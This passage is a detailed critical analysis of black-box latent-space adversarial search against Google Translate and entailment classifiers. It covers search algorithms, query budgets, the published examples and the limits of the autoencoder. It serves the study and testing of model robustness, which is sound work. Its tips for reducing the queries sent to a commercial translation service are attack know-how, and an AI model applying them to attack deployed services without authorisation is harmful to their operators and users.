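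An attacker cannot compute z* directly, so the two algorithms approximate it by drawing random vectors and testing the sentences they produce.

### Iterative stochastic search

The first algorithm works outwards from z₀ in thin shells. For text, each shell is 0.01 wide and receives 100 samples:

1. Start with the radius r = 0.
2. Draw 100 random vectors ε with lengths between r and r + 0.01.
3. Decode z₀ + ε for each one and send the sentences to the attacked system.
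4. If no output passes the test, increase r by 0.01 and go back to step 2.
5. If at least one passes, return the one with the shortest ε.

A shell is very thin compared with the surrounding space. A Gaussian vector with 100 coordinates has a length of about 10 (the square root of 100), and two independent ones are about 14.1 apart. At a radius of 0.26, the search has changed a typical coordinate by only about 0.026.

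Suppose the first sentence to pass the test comes from the 26th shell, between radii 0.25 and 0.26. By then the search has drawn 100 samples from each of 26 shells and used 2,601 queries, including one for the original sentence. This radius is plausible because the average latent distances for three entailment classifiers ranged from 0.12 to 0.26. Reaching 14.1, the typical distance to an unrelated noise vector, would take more than 141,000 queries.

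Zhao, Dua and Singh do not report how many queries their Google Translate examples needed. They say the algorithm needs a lot of computation, and for images they drew 5,000 samples per shell. That is practical against a small classifier on one's own computer, but a paid service might charge for every sentence or limit the number of requests.

Attacks that replace words directly can also use many queries. Li and Yang (2022) report that the leading word-substitution attacks on text classifiers usually needed hundreds or thousands per adversarial example, and that their own method reduced the average by a factor of 3 to 30. Some of these attacks rely on confidence scores, which a translation service does not return. *TextDecepter* (2020) is a closer comparison because it sees only the classifier's final label. It used about 107 to 1,918 queries, depending on the data and the classifier, and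 succeeded in 49% to 81% of cases. The illustration's 2,600 queries exceed these figures, but the comparison gives only the order of magnitude because a label and a translation are different targets.

The attacker can save a few queries in the successful shell by testing the 100 sentences in order of distance and stopping at the first success, because the length of every ε is available before the program sends any queries. The published version sends all 100 and then picks the nearest success.

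### Hybrid shrinking search

The second algorithm starts with a wide search range and narrows it. Zhao, Dua and Singh report that it was about four times faster than the iterative search and found similar examples. They used it for their measurements on classifiers, but the Google Translate examples apparently came from the iterative search.

The search keeps two radii, a lower limit l, which starts at 0, and an upper limit r, which the attacker chooses. In the first phase, it draws 100 samples with lengths between l and r. If any resulting sentence passes, it stores the nearest one, sets r to that sentence's distance and resets l to 0. If none passes, it raises l to the midpoint between l and r, which discards the inner half of the range. The phase ends when the range is narrower than 0.01.

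In the second phase, the program searches shells 0.01 wide, starting just inside the best distance so far and moving inwards. The distance of each success becomes the new best distance. After B failures in a row, the search stops and returns the nearest example it has stored.

The table follows a search with invented results, a starting range of 1 and B = 3.

| Draw | Range | Nearest success | Next step |
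|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 | 0.40 | r becomes 0.40 |
| 2 | 0–0.40 | none | l becomes 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.28 | r becomes 0.28, l returns to 0 |
| 4 | 0–0.28 | none | l becomes 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.14–0.28 | none | l becomes 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.21–0.28 | none | l becomes 0.245 |
| 7 | 0.245–0.28 | none | l becomes 0.2625 |
| 8 | 0.2625–0.28 | none | l becomes 0.27125, first phase ends |
| 9 | 0.27–0.28 | none | one shell inwards |
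| 10 | 0.26–0.27 | none | one shell inwards |
| 11 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.255 | r becomes 0.255, counter returns to 0 |
| 12 | 0.245–0.255 | none | one shell inwards |
| 13 | 0.235–0.245 | none | one shell inwards |
| 14 | 0.225–0.235 | none | third failure in a row, search ends |

The 14 draws took 1,400 queries, and the result lies in the shell where the iterative search in the earlier illustration succeeded after 2,600. The difference would change with other radii. The number of queries in the iterative search grows in proportion to the distance, so an example at a distance of 5 would take about 50,000. In the shrinking search, each failed draw halves the range, so nine failures in a row narrow a range of 5 to less than 0.01. But for an example in the second shell, the iterative search takes only 200 queries, and the shrinking search would normally take more.

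Discarding the inner half after a failed draw makes sense if successes are more common further out, because the next 100 samples then cover the outer half more densely. But the inner half may still contain successes that the draw missed. If the search in the table missed a small group of passing sentences at a distance of about 0.10, it could not have found them after draw 4, because the first phase never went below 0.14 again and the second stopped at 0.225.

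The inner region also received few samples before that. If the program spreads the lengths of ε evenly over each range, draws 1, 2 and 4 together put about seven samples between 0.10 and 0.11, where the iterative search would have put 100. A later success would have reset l to 0 and let the program sample the region again, but there was none. Part of the reduction in queries therefore comes from searching less thoroughly near the original sentence, where the best examples would be.

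The pseudocode requires only that the lengths fall within the range, so the risk depends on how a programmer samples them. Choosing points evenly by volume would make it much worse. In 100 dimensions, a ball with half the radius has 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the volume, so practically every sample would land near the outer edge, and a failed draw would provide almost no information about the half that the algorithm discards.

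### Whether the search must succeed

Zhao, Dua and Singh claim that the iterative search is guaranteed to find an adversarial example, and that the distance to this example is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one. The upper bound holds whenever the search succeeds, but success is not guaranteed in general.

The algorithm stops only when a sentence passes the test, so it runs forever if the decoder cannot produce one. For example, an attacker might want the German word "Mietvertrag" (lease) to appear in the translation. A decoder trained only on short descriptions of everyday scenes may be unable to produce any sentence whose translation contains that word.

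The loop can also run forever when passing sentences do exist. If they all come from one small region around z₀ and the samples miss it, the search moves outwards and never returns. This is unlikely to matter for a classifier with three labels, because sentences with another label are common and the search will eventually decode one, but a probing function can be much harder to satisfy.

A success far from z₀ may be of little use. Nearly all the Gaussian vectors used to train the generator had lengths between 8 and 12. If z₀ has length 10, adding a random vector of length 6.6 typically gives a vector of length about 12, since the two are nearly at right angles and √(10² + 6.6²) ≈ 12. Beyond about the 660th shell, which the search reaches after some 66,000 queries, most vectors are longer than nearly all those used in training, so there is little reason to expect the generator to produce sensible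 codes.

The shrinking search stops, but it may have nothing to return. It succeeds only if the starting range contains passing sentences and at least one sample hits one of them. The pseudocode ends by returning the stored example and doesn't handle the case where there is none. Zhao, Dua and Singh give neither the starting range nor B for their text experiments. A very wide range is safer, but it spreads the first 100 samples thinly. With a range of 10 and evenly spread lengths, only one of them would fall within 0.1 of z₀.

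In OpenAttack, each round of the search draws ten samples by adding a random amount, initially between −0.05 and 0.05, to every coordinate of z₀. The limits double after every failed round, and after six failures the search stops and reports no result. It therefore sends at most 60 sentences, plus a repeat of the successful sentence if it finds one.

This low limit changes what the search can find. With 100-coordinate noise vectors, as in the original attack, the vectors added in the first round have lengths of about 0.29, and hardly any are shorter than 0.25, so the program skips the first 25 shells of the iterative search. In the sixth round the lengths are about 9.2, roughly two thirds of the distance to an unrelated noise vector.

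OpenAttack's default setting loads a model trained on a different dataset, passes the input once through an autoencoder with some noise, and tests the single sentence that comes out, without any search. Comparisons that use this setting don't measure the method of Zhao, Dua and Singh, even though the documentation cites their paper.

### What 100 random directions cover

One hundred samples per shell leave almost all of the shell unexplored, because two random directions in 100 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so most pairs are 78 to 102 degrees apart.

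Suppose the shortest route from z₀ to the nearest passing sentence lies in one direction. The closest of 100 random directions will typically have a cosine of about 0.25 with that direction, an angle of about 75 degrees. To get one within 45 degrees, the attacker would need about 10¹⁶ samples.

The search can still succeed, because a passing region may be wide enough to enter from many directions, but it will usually overestimate the distance. For example, if every point beyond a flat boundary passes the test and the boundary is 0.05 from z₀, a step of 0.05 straight towards it is enough, but a step with a cosine of 0.25 to that direction has to be four times as long, 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20. The iterative search would probably succeed slightly before 0.20, since every shell brings 100 new directions, but the distance it found would still be more than three times the true minimum. It would also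 use close to 2,000 queries, when 600 would be enough if a sample in the sixth shell pointed the right way.

In practice, each region that decodes to a single sentence borders many others, and several of them may pass the test, so the overestimate may be smaller. The algorithms don't show how large it is. Repeating the search with new random vectors would show how much the result varies, but it would require another full set of queries.

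Drawing more samples per shell improves the best cosine only slowly. With 5,000 samples, the number used for images, it rises from about 0.25 to about 0.35, and the text attack in the 26th shell would take 130,000 queries instead of 2,600. A method that used earlier results could choose better directions, but the test returns only yes or no, and the iterative search does not use earlier failures when it draws the next 100 samples.

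### Avoiding repeated queries

The attacker can skip the query for many samples, because whole regions of the latent space decode to the same sentence, and the attacker already has its translation.

The interpolations of Zhao, Kim and colleagues suggest how large these regions can be. Each of their printed lines between two random vectors has seven points. If the end points are typical noise vectors, neighbouring points are about 2.4 apart, more than 200 times the width of a shell, yet some neighbours decode to identical sentences. The regions may be smaller in the model used for the attack, because its adversarial sentences appeared within a few tenths of z₀. It is not known how often its samples repeated a sentence, but repeats are very likely in the first shells, where all the points are within a few hundredths of one another.

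The program can avoid repeated queries by storing each sentence it sends together with its translation. It then decodes each sample and queries the translator only if the sentence is new. If the 2,600 samples in the earlier illustration decoded to 150 different sentences (an invented number), the search would need 150 queries and find the same example. Neither of the published algorithms includes this step, and OpenAttack also resends repeated sentences.

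The list works only if the translator always translates a given sentence the same way. Some systems based on language models choose words partly at random, so a second query could reveal an error that the first did not. For these systems, the attacker would have to decide how many times to try each sentence.

An attacker can save further queries when part of the probing function depends only on the source sentence. In the search for missing verbs, the English sentence had to contain two verbs, so the attacker can discard any decoded sentence with only one before querying the translation system. This filter does not change which examples the search can find, because the discarded sentences could not have succeeded.

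## What the search found in Google Translate

A changed output does not prove that a translator has failed, because a new sentence should normally get a new translation. For example, if the search turns "People sitting on the floor" into "People standing on the field", the German from Google Translate should change too.

### Defining success for a translation

Zhao and colleagues therefore test each result with a probing function, written

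b(s, t) ∈ {0, 1}

for an English sentence s and its German translation t, with the value 1 if the pair has the property that the attacker is looking for. If M(s) stands for the translation that Google Translate returns for s, the search looks for

z* = argmin ‖z̃ − z₀‖ subject to b(s̃, M(s̃)) = 1, where s̃ = dec(G(z̃))

This formula differs from the one for classifiers only in its condition, and the attacker does not need to retrain their own networks. The original sentence determines only z₀, the point where the search starts, and neither it nor its translation appears in the condition.

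An attacker can write a probing function for any error that can be recognised from the words. For lost negations, for example, b could be 1 when the English contains "not" and the German contains neither "nicht" nor a form of "kein". This would catch a translation that says the doctor has signed the form when the English says the doctor has not. It would also flag some correct translations, such as "Es ist schwer" (it is difficult) for "It is not easy", so a German speaker would have to check each flagged translation.

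Zhao and colleagues tried two probing functions on Google's English-to-German system as it stood on 15 October 2017:

- b₁(s, t) = 1 if t contains the word "stehen" (to stand).
- b₂(s, t) = 1 if s contains two verbs and t contains a translation of only one of them.

The published examples are three pairs of sentences for the first function and four for the second. Each pair has an original sentence and a new one, with both translations. Google can change its models at any time, so the same sentences may now get different translations than when they were tested. Later tests found other failures. *Translate your gibberish* (2023) reports that Google, DeepL and Yandex translated nonsensical Russian input but could not translate some English phrases that seemed meaningful.

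### Making "stehen" appear

The three pairs for the first function all replace sitting with standing.

| Original sentence | New sentence | Translation of the new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk. | A man and woman stand on the bench. | Ein Mann und eine Frau stehen auf der Bank. |
| Asian women are sitting in a Restraunt. | Asian kids are standing in a Restraunt. | Asiatische Kinder stehen in einem Restaurant. |
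| People sitting on the floor. | People standing on the field. | Leute, die auf dem Feld stehen. |

All three translations are correct. "Stehen" appears in the German because "stand" or "standing" appears in the English. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such examples expose no weakness, because the translation system is quite strong. They suggest using them for language learning instead. A German speaker learning English could choose a German word and see which English sentences produce it.

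Both English sentences in the second pair misspell "restaurant", probably because the decoder learned the misspelling from the crowd workers' text. Google Translate still produced the correct German word, which is a small point in its favour.

The first probing function cannot separate faults from correct translations because it checks only the German. An attacker could also require that the English not contain any form of "stand". Even then, some successes would be correct translations, since German also uses "stehen" for upright objects. For example, "The glasses are on the table" becomes "Die Gläser stehen auf dem Tisch".

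Ebrahimi and colleagues avoided this problem when they tried to put a chosen word into a translation. Their misspellings never formed another German word, so nothing in the altered sentence justified a new English word such as "psychopath".

Their results also suggest that the attack's success depends heavily on the target word. In the easiest version, they tried to replace a word with the one the translator ranked second most likely at that position. When they aimed for the 100th most likely word instead, the success rate was more than ten times lower. "Stehen" was probably an easy target for Zhao and colleagues, because photograph captions often describe people sitting or standing. The form of the word also affects the difficulty. "Stehen" is the infinitive and the plural form, whereas a sentence about one man standing would use "steht". The three original sentences and the three new ones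 all have plural subjects.

### Looking for missing verbs

The second probing function compares the English with the German. Zhao and colleagues start by noting that a sentence such as "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating" has two verbs and both appear in its translation, as "sitzen" and "essen".

| Original sentence | New sentence | Translation of the new sentence | Word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
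| People sitting in a dim restaurant eating. | People sitting in a living room eating. | Leute, die in einem Wohnzimmeressen sitzen. | people who in a living-room-meal sit |
| Elderly people walking down a city street. | A man walking down a street playing. | Ein Mann, der eine Straße entlang spielt. | a man who a street along plays |
| A man looks back while laughing and walking. | A man is laughing walking down the ground. | Ein Mann lacht auf dem Boden. | a man laughs on the ground |
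| She is cooking food while wearing a dress. | She is cooking dressed for a wedding. | Sie kocht für eine Hochzeit. | she cooks for a wedding |

In the first pair, the German for "eating" is still present, but as part of "Wohnzimmeressen", a compound of "Wohnzimmer" (living room) and "essen" (to eat). The last part of a German compound determines what kind of thing it refers to, so this would be a meal in or for a living room, and the translation describes people sitting in it. Zhao and colleagues translate the German back as "People sitting in a living room", which omits the odd noun and makes the German seem more sensible than it is.

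The translation of the original sentence was also flawed. It reads "Leute, die in einem dim Restaurant essen sitzen", or word for word "people who in a dim restaurant eat sit". The system left "dim" in English and put two verbs next to each other without an "und" (and), which is ungrammatical. The probing function did not count this as a failure because both verbs were present. If the new translation had had a space between "Wohnzimmer" and "essen", it would have had the same faulty structure as the old one, and the search would have continued. The system therefore already had difficulty with this kind of sentence before the search changed it. Still, the new translation is clearly wrong, and a person might write the English sentence that produced it.

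The translation in the second pair contains "spielt" (plays) but no verb for walking. This is also a clear error, although a smaller one, because a reader might guess from the preposition "entlang" (along) that the man is moving down the street. A correct version would be "Ein Mann, der spielend eine Straße entlanggeht".

The third pair is weaker evidence. Google Translate translated the original well, as "Ein Mann schaut beim Lachen und Gehen zurück" (a man looks back while laughing and walking). Its translation of the new sentence omits the walking, but the new English sentence is faulty. It has no comma or conjunction between "laughing" and "walking", and English speakers don't say that someone walks "down the ground". A human translator would have to guess what the writer meant, and might ask. The omission is therefore little evidence of how the system treats well-formed English.

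In the fourth pair, the translation of the original is again correct: "Sie kocht Essen, während sie ein Kleid trägt" (she cooks food while she wears a dress). The new sentence is unusual but grammatical, and it means that a woman dressed for a wedding is cooking. The system dropped "dressed", so the German means that she is cooking for a wedding ("Sie kocht für eine Hochzeit"). This is probably the most harmful of the four errors for a user because the German is fluent and plausible, whereas a reader who sees "Wohnzimmeressen" will suspect a mistake.

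So three of the four translations are clear errors in response to understandable English, and the third pair is doubtful.

### How the program could recognise a missing verb

Two of the four pairs do not fit the description of the probing function well. Zhao and colleagues say that the new sentence must contain "both the verbs", which suggests the two verbs of the original. But the original in the second pair has only one verb, "walking", so "playing" must have come from the new sentence. In the fourth pair, the original's verbs are "cooking" and "wearing", but the new sentence does not contain "wearing". Zhao and colleagues highlight the noun "dress" in the original, with "Kleid" as its translation. They probably ran a looser function than the one they described, or adapted it to each sentence.

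They also do not explain how the program recognised a verb in the German. The simplest method, searching the translation for the letters "essen", would miss the best-known example because it would count the end of "Wohnzimmeressen" as the verb. It could also count the noun "Essen" (food), as in "Sie kocht Essen", as the verb.

Looking only for whole words would solve that problem, but the program would then report missing verbs in some correct translations. German often combines a verb with a direction, as in "hinuntergehen" (to walk down), which a search for the separate word "gehen" would miss. The translator might also use a synonym or turn the verb into a noun, as it did in "beim Lachen und Gehen".

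A more reliable program would use a parser to find the verbs in both languages, reduce them to their dictionary forms and compare them with a list of possible translations. Even this would produce false alarms. "The man goes fishing" has two English verb forms, but "Der Mann angelt" is a correct translation with one. The function would also miss some serious failures, such as a translation that lost both verbs, because it counts a translation as a success only if exactly one of them is present.

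Zhao, Dua and Singh (2018) describe image and text experiments on *natural adversary*, the page for their released code, but don't mention translation. Anyone repeating the translation experiment would probably have to write their own verb test, and the number of successes would depend on how they wrote it.

### Whether the system drops gerunds

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the second test that Google's English-to-German system often drops an English word that acts as a gerund. The examples do not support this general conclusion well.

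A gerund is an "-ing" form used as a noun, like "eating" in "Eating takes time". In "People sitting in a living room eating", the same form is a participle, because it describes what the people are doing. The missing "walking" in the second and third pairs is a participle too. If "gerund" loosely means any "-ing" form, three of the four pairs fit, but "dressed" still doesn't, because it is a past participle.

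The system also translated many "-ing" forms. In the second pair it translated "playing" but lost "walking", and in the third it translated "laughing". In the original sentences it translated "laughing", "walking", "cooking" and "wearing" correctly.

All four new sentences also have a second verb form without a connecting word such as "and" or "while". In the originals of the last two pairs, such words connect the verbs, and the German keeps all of them. English readers can usually tell that the people sitting are also the people eating. German more often needs a conjunction or a separate clause to show this, so the system has to restructure the sentence instead of translating it piece by piece. The translation of the restaurant sentence, with "essen" and "sitzen" side by side, would then be a milder case of the same problem.

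This explanation is only a guess from four examples, but an attacker could have tested it with a few more queries that add a connecting word, such as "People sitting in a living room and eating" or "She is cooking while dressed for a wedding". If the missing verbs then appeared in most of the translations, the lack of a connecting word would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps the unusual combination of cooking and weddings. Zhao and colleagues report no such tests.

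The word "often" is a separate problem because it is a claim about frequency, which the search was not designed to measure. The search keeps sampling until it finds a missing verb, so every example it returns has one. If the system lost a verb in only one of every thousand two-verb sentences, a search that sent 2,600 different sentences of this kind would still have about a 93% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.999²⁶⁰⁰). The published example would look the same if the system failed on half of such sentences.

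### What similarity to the original adds

In an attack on a classifier, nobody has labelled the new sentence, so the attacker assumes the original's label is still correct because the two sentences are similar.

The second probing function compares the new English sentence with its own translation, so it does not rely on this assumption. A German translation of "She is cooking dressed for a wedding" should mention how she is dressed, whatever sentence the search started from. Leaving that out would still be an error if someone had typed the sentence without using a latent space.

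All four pairs would have failed if success had required the source to keep its meaning, because the new sentences do not mean the same as the originals. The differences include a living room versus a dim restaurant, and one man playing in the street versus a group of elderly people walking.

Similarity can still help someone understand an error. If two sentences differ in one respect and only one gets a bad translation, that difference may be the cause. The restaurant pair comes closest to this, since only the place changes, but "dim restaurant" and "living room" differ in several ways and the first translation was already faulty. In the wedding pair, the new sentence loses "food", "while", "wearing" and the noun "dress", and gains "dressed" and the wedding, so any of these changes could have caused the failure.

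Similarity can also keep a search relevant. A tester who cares about hotel reviews might find failures on similar sentences by starting the search from real reviews. But the tester would need an autoencoder trained on such reviews, and the sentences found would still have to be ones that real customers might write.

For the first probing function, similarity between the original and altered sentences adds no evidence that the translator made an error. A correct translation could contain "stehen" only if "sitting" became "standing" in the source, so even the closest possible successful attack would change the source's meaning.

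### The missing success rate and comparison

Zhao and colleagues do not report how many original sentences they tried on Google Translate, how many searches succeeded, how many queries they used, or how far the seven new sentences were from their originals in the latent space. Their classifier experiments were more thorough. For the entailment classifiers, they averaged the latent distances over 1,260 test sentences.

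Ebrahimi and colleagues remarked in their 2018 paper that neither the number of queries nor the success rate of the latent-space attack is clear. They published both figures for their own attacks on translators they had trained themselves. They calculated the success rate by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of sentences in the test set, which was about 1,100 per language pair.

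Their random black-box attacker needed about 7,800 queries on average to remove a chosen word from translations of German sentences, while the attacker with gradients needed about 1,900. These averages include failed attempts. The successful black-box attacks changed 6.5 characters on average, compared with 1.9 for the attacks with gradients.

The four missing-verb examples don't show how often the search succeeds, because Zhao and colleagues don't report the number of attempts. The search was very effective if they found four translation failures in five sentences, but it rarely worked if they had to try 500 sentences to find those four. They may also have found many more failures and picked four that were easy to explain.

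The seven chosen pairs show that a search with only black-box access could find sentences that a commercial translator mistranslated, at least three of them in understandable English. One verified mistranslation is enough to show this. The examples also give developers specific sentences to investigate. They don't show how often the system failed. They also don't cover longer texts or other languages, because all seven sentences are short English captions translated into German.

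Zhao and colleagues also cannot show that the latent space was useful, because they report no comparison with simpler ways of finding translation errors. The simplest alternative is to translate ordinary captions, which a parser could select from the SNLI corpus by looking for sentences with two verbs. If the translator lost a verb in 20 out of 1,000 randomly selected captions, the failure rate would be about 2%, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. This test would estimate how often the error occurs and also provide 20 examples written by people.

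An attacker could also replace words directly. In "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating", they could replace "dim restaurant" with "kitchen", "park", "train" or "living room". Using "living room" produces exactly the sentence that Google Translate got wrong, without an autoencoder, a generator or an inverter. Trying 50 places would take 50 queries. The wedding sentence would be much harder to reach this way, because several words and the sentence structure change at once. If the latent search has an advantage, it is more likely to be in examples like that one.

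A fair comparison would give each method the same number of queries, such as 5,000, and use the same verb test throughout. German speakers would then check the successes without knowing which method had produced them, and reject any with faulty English or an acceptable translation. The most efficient method would be the one with the most confirmed errors per 1,000 queries. Counting different kinds of error separately would also be useful, since developers would learn little more from 50 variants of "Wohnzimmeressen" than from the first.

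## Whether a nearby latent point is a natural sentence with the same meaning

The search is meant to produce sentences that people might write and that differ little from the original. If it does, a changed output suggests a fault even when nobody has labelled or translated the new sentence. This argument has four premises:

1. The decoded sentences are natural.
2. Points that are close in the latent space decode to sentences with similar meanings.
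3. The inverter starts the search at a point that represents the original sentence.
4. When the new sentence is close to the original and the output changes, the system has made an error.

Zhao, Dua and Singh measured this only for textual entailment, the task the SNLI corpus was built for, and not for translation. They used the same generator and inverter as in their attack on Google Translate. An entailment classifier compares a caption with a second sentence, the hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The researchers kept the caption fixed and searched for a hypothesis near the original one that changed the label.

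They attacked three classifiers. The simplest averages the word vectors of each sentence, so it ignores word order. The second is an LSTM. The third is a TreeLSTM, which combines the words according to the sentence's grammatical structure.

### Whether the sentences are natural

Zhao, Dua and Singh ran a pilot study with human raters. For each of 20 caption-hypothesis pairs, they generated one adversarial hypothesis against the LSTM and one against the TreeLSTM. They collected four responses to each question.

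| Share of "yes" answers | Against the LSTM | Against the TreeLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new sentence grammatical? | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Is it similar to the original? | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Four responses on each of 20 sentences make 80 answers, so raters rejected the grammar about 11 times for the LSTM and 18 times for the TreeLSTM. The difference between the two classifiers could easily be due to chance. The raters also did not judge the original hypotheses, so the study had no baseline. Crowd workers wrote those hypotheses, and some are fragments or contain spelling mistakes, so they might not have scored 1.0 either.

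Even so, the results are better than one would expect from the original ARAE's garbled random samples. A search that stays near a real sentence probably produces points that are easier to decode than random noise vectors.

However, a grammatical sentence can still be unnatural. One of the random samples that Zhao, Kim and colleagues printed is "A woman is trying on a microscope", which describes something that nobody does. The raters did not have to say whether a person might plausibly write each sentence. A tester looking for errors that real users will encounter would need to ask that too.

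### Whether small steps preserve meaning

Zhao, Dua and Singh also printed ten sentences that their model generated near two originals, and described the generated sentences as grammatical and close in meaning. The first original is "Some dogs are running on a deserted beach." In its variants, the dogs run on a grassy field or down a hill, or walk along a path, and two of the variants have only one dog.

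The second original is "A man playing an electric guitar on stage." In its variants, the man is playing an electric guitar, an acoustic guitar, an accordion, then "with an electronic device" and finally "with an elephant". All of these are grammatical, and most would pass as captions for similar photographs. But a correct translation uses different words for an accordion and a guitar, so the translation should change. The list doesn't include latent distances, so it is unclear whether the elephant sentence was further from the original than the acoustic guitar sentence.

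The pilot study has the same kind of problem, because "similar" can mean several things. One rater might accept the accordion sentence because a man is still playing an instrument, and another might reject it. The share of "yes" answers was lower for the TreeLSTM (0.58 against 0.81), whose adversarial sentences were also further away in the latent space. This fits the idea that people see more distant sentences as less similar. With 80 independent answers per classifier, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.14, but answers about the same sentence tend to agree. If they counted as only 20 observations per classifier, one for each sentence, the margin would be about 0.28, which is larger than the difference of 0.23.

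Zhao, Kim and colleagues had already tested the ARAE's smoothness in two ways. First, they compared the code of each of 250 sentences with the codes of 100 other sentences, each at most five word edits away. They measured the cosine of the angle between the codes, which is 1 for codes that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average cosine was much higher for the ARAE than for a plain autoencoder, and it rose early in training.

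Five edits are a lot in a short sentence, though. Four are enough to turn "Two dogs are running" into "A man is sleeping". High cosines for pairs like this don't show that the codes capture meaning.

The average cosine can also be high because all the codes point in roughly the same direction. For codes with norm 1, the average cosine between two randomly chosen sentences equals 1 minus the total variance of the codes. If the total variance were 0.2, unrelated sentences would already average 0.8. The test would be more informative if it compared pairs of similar sentences with random pairs from the same model.

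For the second test, they swapped words in a sentence k times, encoded the scrambled version and measured how well the decoder could recover the original. The table gives the average negative log-probability of the original sentence, so lower values are better.

| Model | No swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 3 swaps | 4 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 1.06 | 4.51 | 6.61 | 9.14 | 9.97 |
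| ARAE | 2.19 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 6.86 | 7.47 |

The plain autoencoder was better at reproducing intact sentences, but the ARAE did better after even one swap. With four swaps, the ARAE typically assigned the original sentence about 12 times as much probability as the plain autoencoder did, since e^(9.97 − 7.47) ≈ 12. Both probabilities were very small, and the ARAE's was roughly 1 in 1,750.

In the printed examples of how the ARAE handles an unfamiliar code, it turned "A woman sunglasses wearing" back into the original, "A woman wearing sunglasses". From "Pets down the galloping street", a scrambled version of "Pets galloping down the street", it produced "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine", which is more natural but drops the galloping and adds a ravine. These examples support the claim that nearby codes decode to readable text more than the claim that they keep the meaning.

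### Why training does not keep similar sentences together

Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2020) found in *Educating Text Autoencoders* that an autoencoder can do well on its training objective and still place unrelated sequences next to each other. They tested this on artificial data with the adversarial autoencoder, which has a fixed prior instead of a learned generator.

They drew five random strings of 50 zeros and ones, and made 100 variants of each by flipping every digit with a probability of 0.2. Variants of the same string differ in 16 digits on average, and variants of different strings in about 25, so the 500 sequences formed five clusters. The encoder turned each sequence into a pair of numbers so that the codes could be plotted on a plane.

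The model reconstructed all 500 sequences perfectly, and its second network could not distinguish their codes from random samples from the prior. Yet the five clusters were mixed in the latent space. Repeating the experiment with five-dimensional codes gave similar results.

The objective does not favor putting similar sentences close together. Suppose that the codes of "A man is sleeping" and "Two dogs are running" trade places, and that the decoder changes to match. The model reconstructs both sentences as well as before, and the set of codes is the same, so the second network cannot detect the swap. Shen and colleagues prove that the best achievable reconstruction score is the same for every one-to-one assignment of sentences to a given set of codes.

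The proof assumes an encoder that can learn any assignment, and a decoder whose log-probabilities change only gradually as the code moves:

|log p(x | c₁) − log p(x | c₂)| ≤ L · ‖c₁ − c₂‖

where L is a constant. A gradual change in probability is thus compatible with unrelated neighbours. As a point moves from one code to the next, the first sentence becomes less likely and the second more likely, whatever they say.

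Their remedy is a denoising autoencoder. The encoder receives a damaged copy of a sentence, and the decoder has to reconstruct the original. In their main experiments on text, they deleted each word with a probability of 0.3. Similar sentences can turn into the same damaged copy, and the decoder then has to spread its probability over several possible originals. It can do this with a lower reconstruction loss if their codes are close together.

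Shen and colleagues express this advantage as a bound. Let n sentences form clusters of K members, and let the damage turn a sentence into any member of its own cluster with equal probability. The average log-probability of the correct original is then at most

(1/n²) · Σ log σ(L · ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖) − log K

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and the sum covers all pairs i, j from different clusters. A pair with identical codes contributes log ½, and its contribution rises towards 0 as the codes move apart. The model can therefore reach a higher score by separating the clusters. The term log K is the cost of not knowing which member of the cluster was the original.

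When they flipped digits at random during training on the artificial data, the same architecture kept the five clusters apart.

These theorems and the experiment with artificial data concern the adversarial autoencoder, but the argument about exchanging codes seems to apply to the ARAE too, because its critic also receives only codes, without information about which sentence each belongs to. Shen and colleagues tested the ARAE on Yelp reviews. For each test sentence, they found the ten others closest in wording and checked how many of them were among the k nearest in the latent space. The ARAE recovered less than 1% of them. Their denoising model had the highest rate, 1.5 to 2 times that of the adversarial autoencoder.

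The low rate does not mean that the ARAE's neighbours were random, because a random selection of 100 from the 127,000 test sentences would contain, on average, less than 0.1% of the ten closest. The test also measures shared words rather than meaning, and it does not count related sentences outside the top ten. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that short distances reliably indicate similar sentences.

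It also seems to contradict the high cosines that Zhao, Kim and colleagues reported. This may be partly because they used simpler text. The ARAE's codes may also have all been fairly close in direction, in which case similar sentences would have high cosines without being nearest neighbours.

Shen and colleagues found that even a randomly initialized, untrained recurrent encoder placed similarly worded sentences fairly close together. They suspect that training for reconstruction alone preserves this arrangement. Their theorem shows that training with a prior does not guarantee it, but a particular network may still have it to some degree. The attack used a convolutional encoder and short captions, and nobody has published such a test for that setup.

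Shen and colleagues also tried to change the tense of Yelp sentences by adding or subtracting a vector, which was the average code of 100 past-tense sentences minus that of 100 present-tense ones. The tense changed in 17.2% of cases with the ARAE and 50.3% with the denoising model. The offset tests in the ARAE paper had much higher match rates, but they allowed 100 attempts per vector, whereas Shen and colleagues decoded each vector once.

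The ARAE can make a sentence unnatural as well as change its meaning. For example, it turned "had they informed me of the charge i would n't have waited" into "amazing egg of the may i actually!" In another case, it left "enjoy" in the present tense and changed a hookah lounge to a "25th lounge".

Both Yelp tests examined codes, whereas the attack moves noise vectors, possibly in steps smaller than the tense offset. But the generator is continuous, so a small step in the noise vector produces a small step in the code. If neighbouring codes belong to unrelated sentences, neighbouring noise vectors can also lead to unrelated sentences.

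### Whether the search starts in the right place

The latent distances in the entailment experiments are tiny, so even a small inverter error matters. A typical noise vector has a length of about 10, and the average distance to an adversarial example was 0.12 for the weakest classifier. If the inverter missed the best starting point by 2% of the vector's length, the error would be 0.2, which is larger than that average distance.

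Zhao, Dua and Singh do not report how often the inverted vector decodes back to the original sentence. They saw an improvement from fine-tuning this vector, which suggests that the inverter alone did not find the best starting point. They also had to carefully balance the sizes of the generator, the critic and the inverter to keep training from collapsing.

The search for variants of the guitar sentence may have started from a poor reconstruction. The original reads "A man playing an electric guitar on stage", but all five variants begin "A man is playing" and none mentions a stage. If the search had started from an exact reconstruction, at least one variant might have kept "on stage". The starting point may already have decoded to "A man is playing an electric guitar". Five selected examples cannot show whether it did, but decoding the unperturbed vector would.

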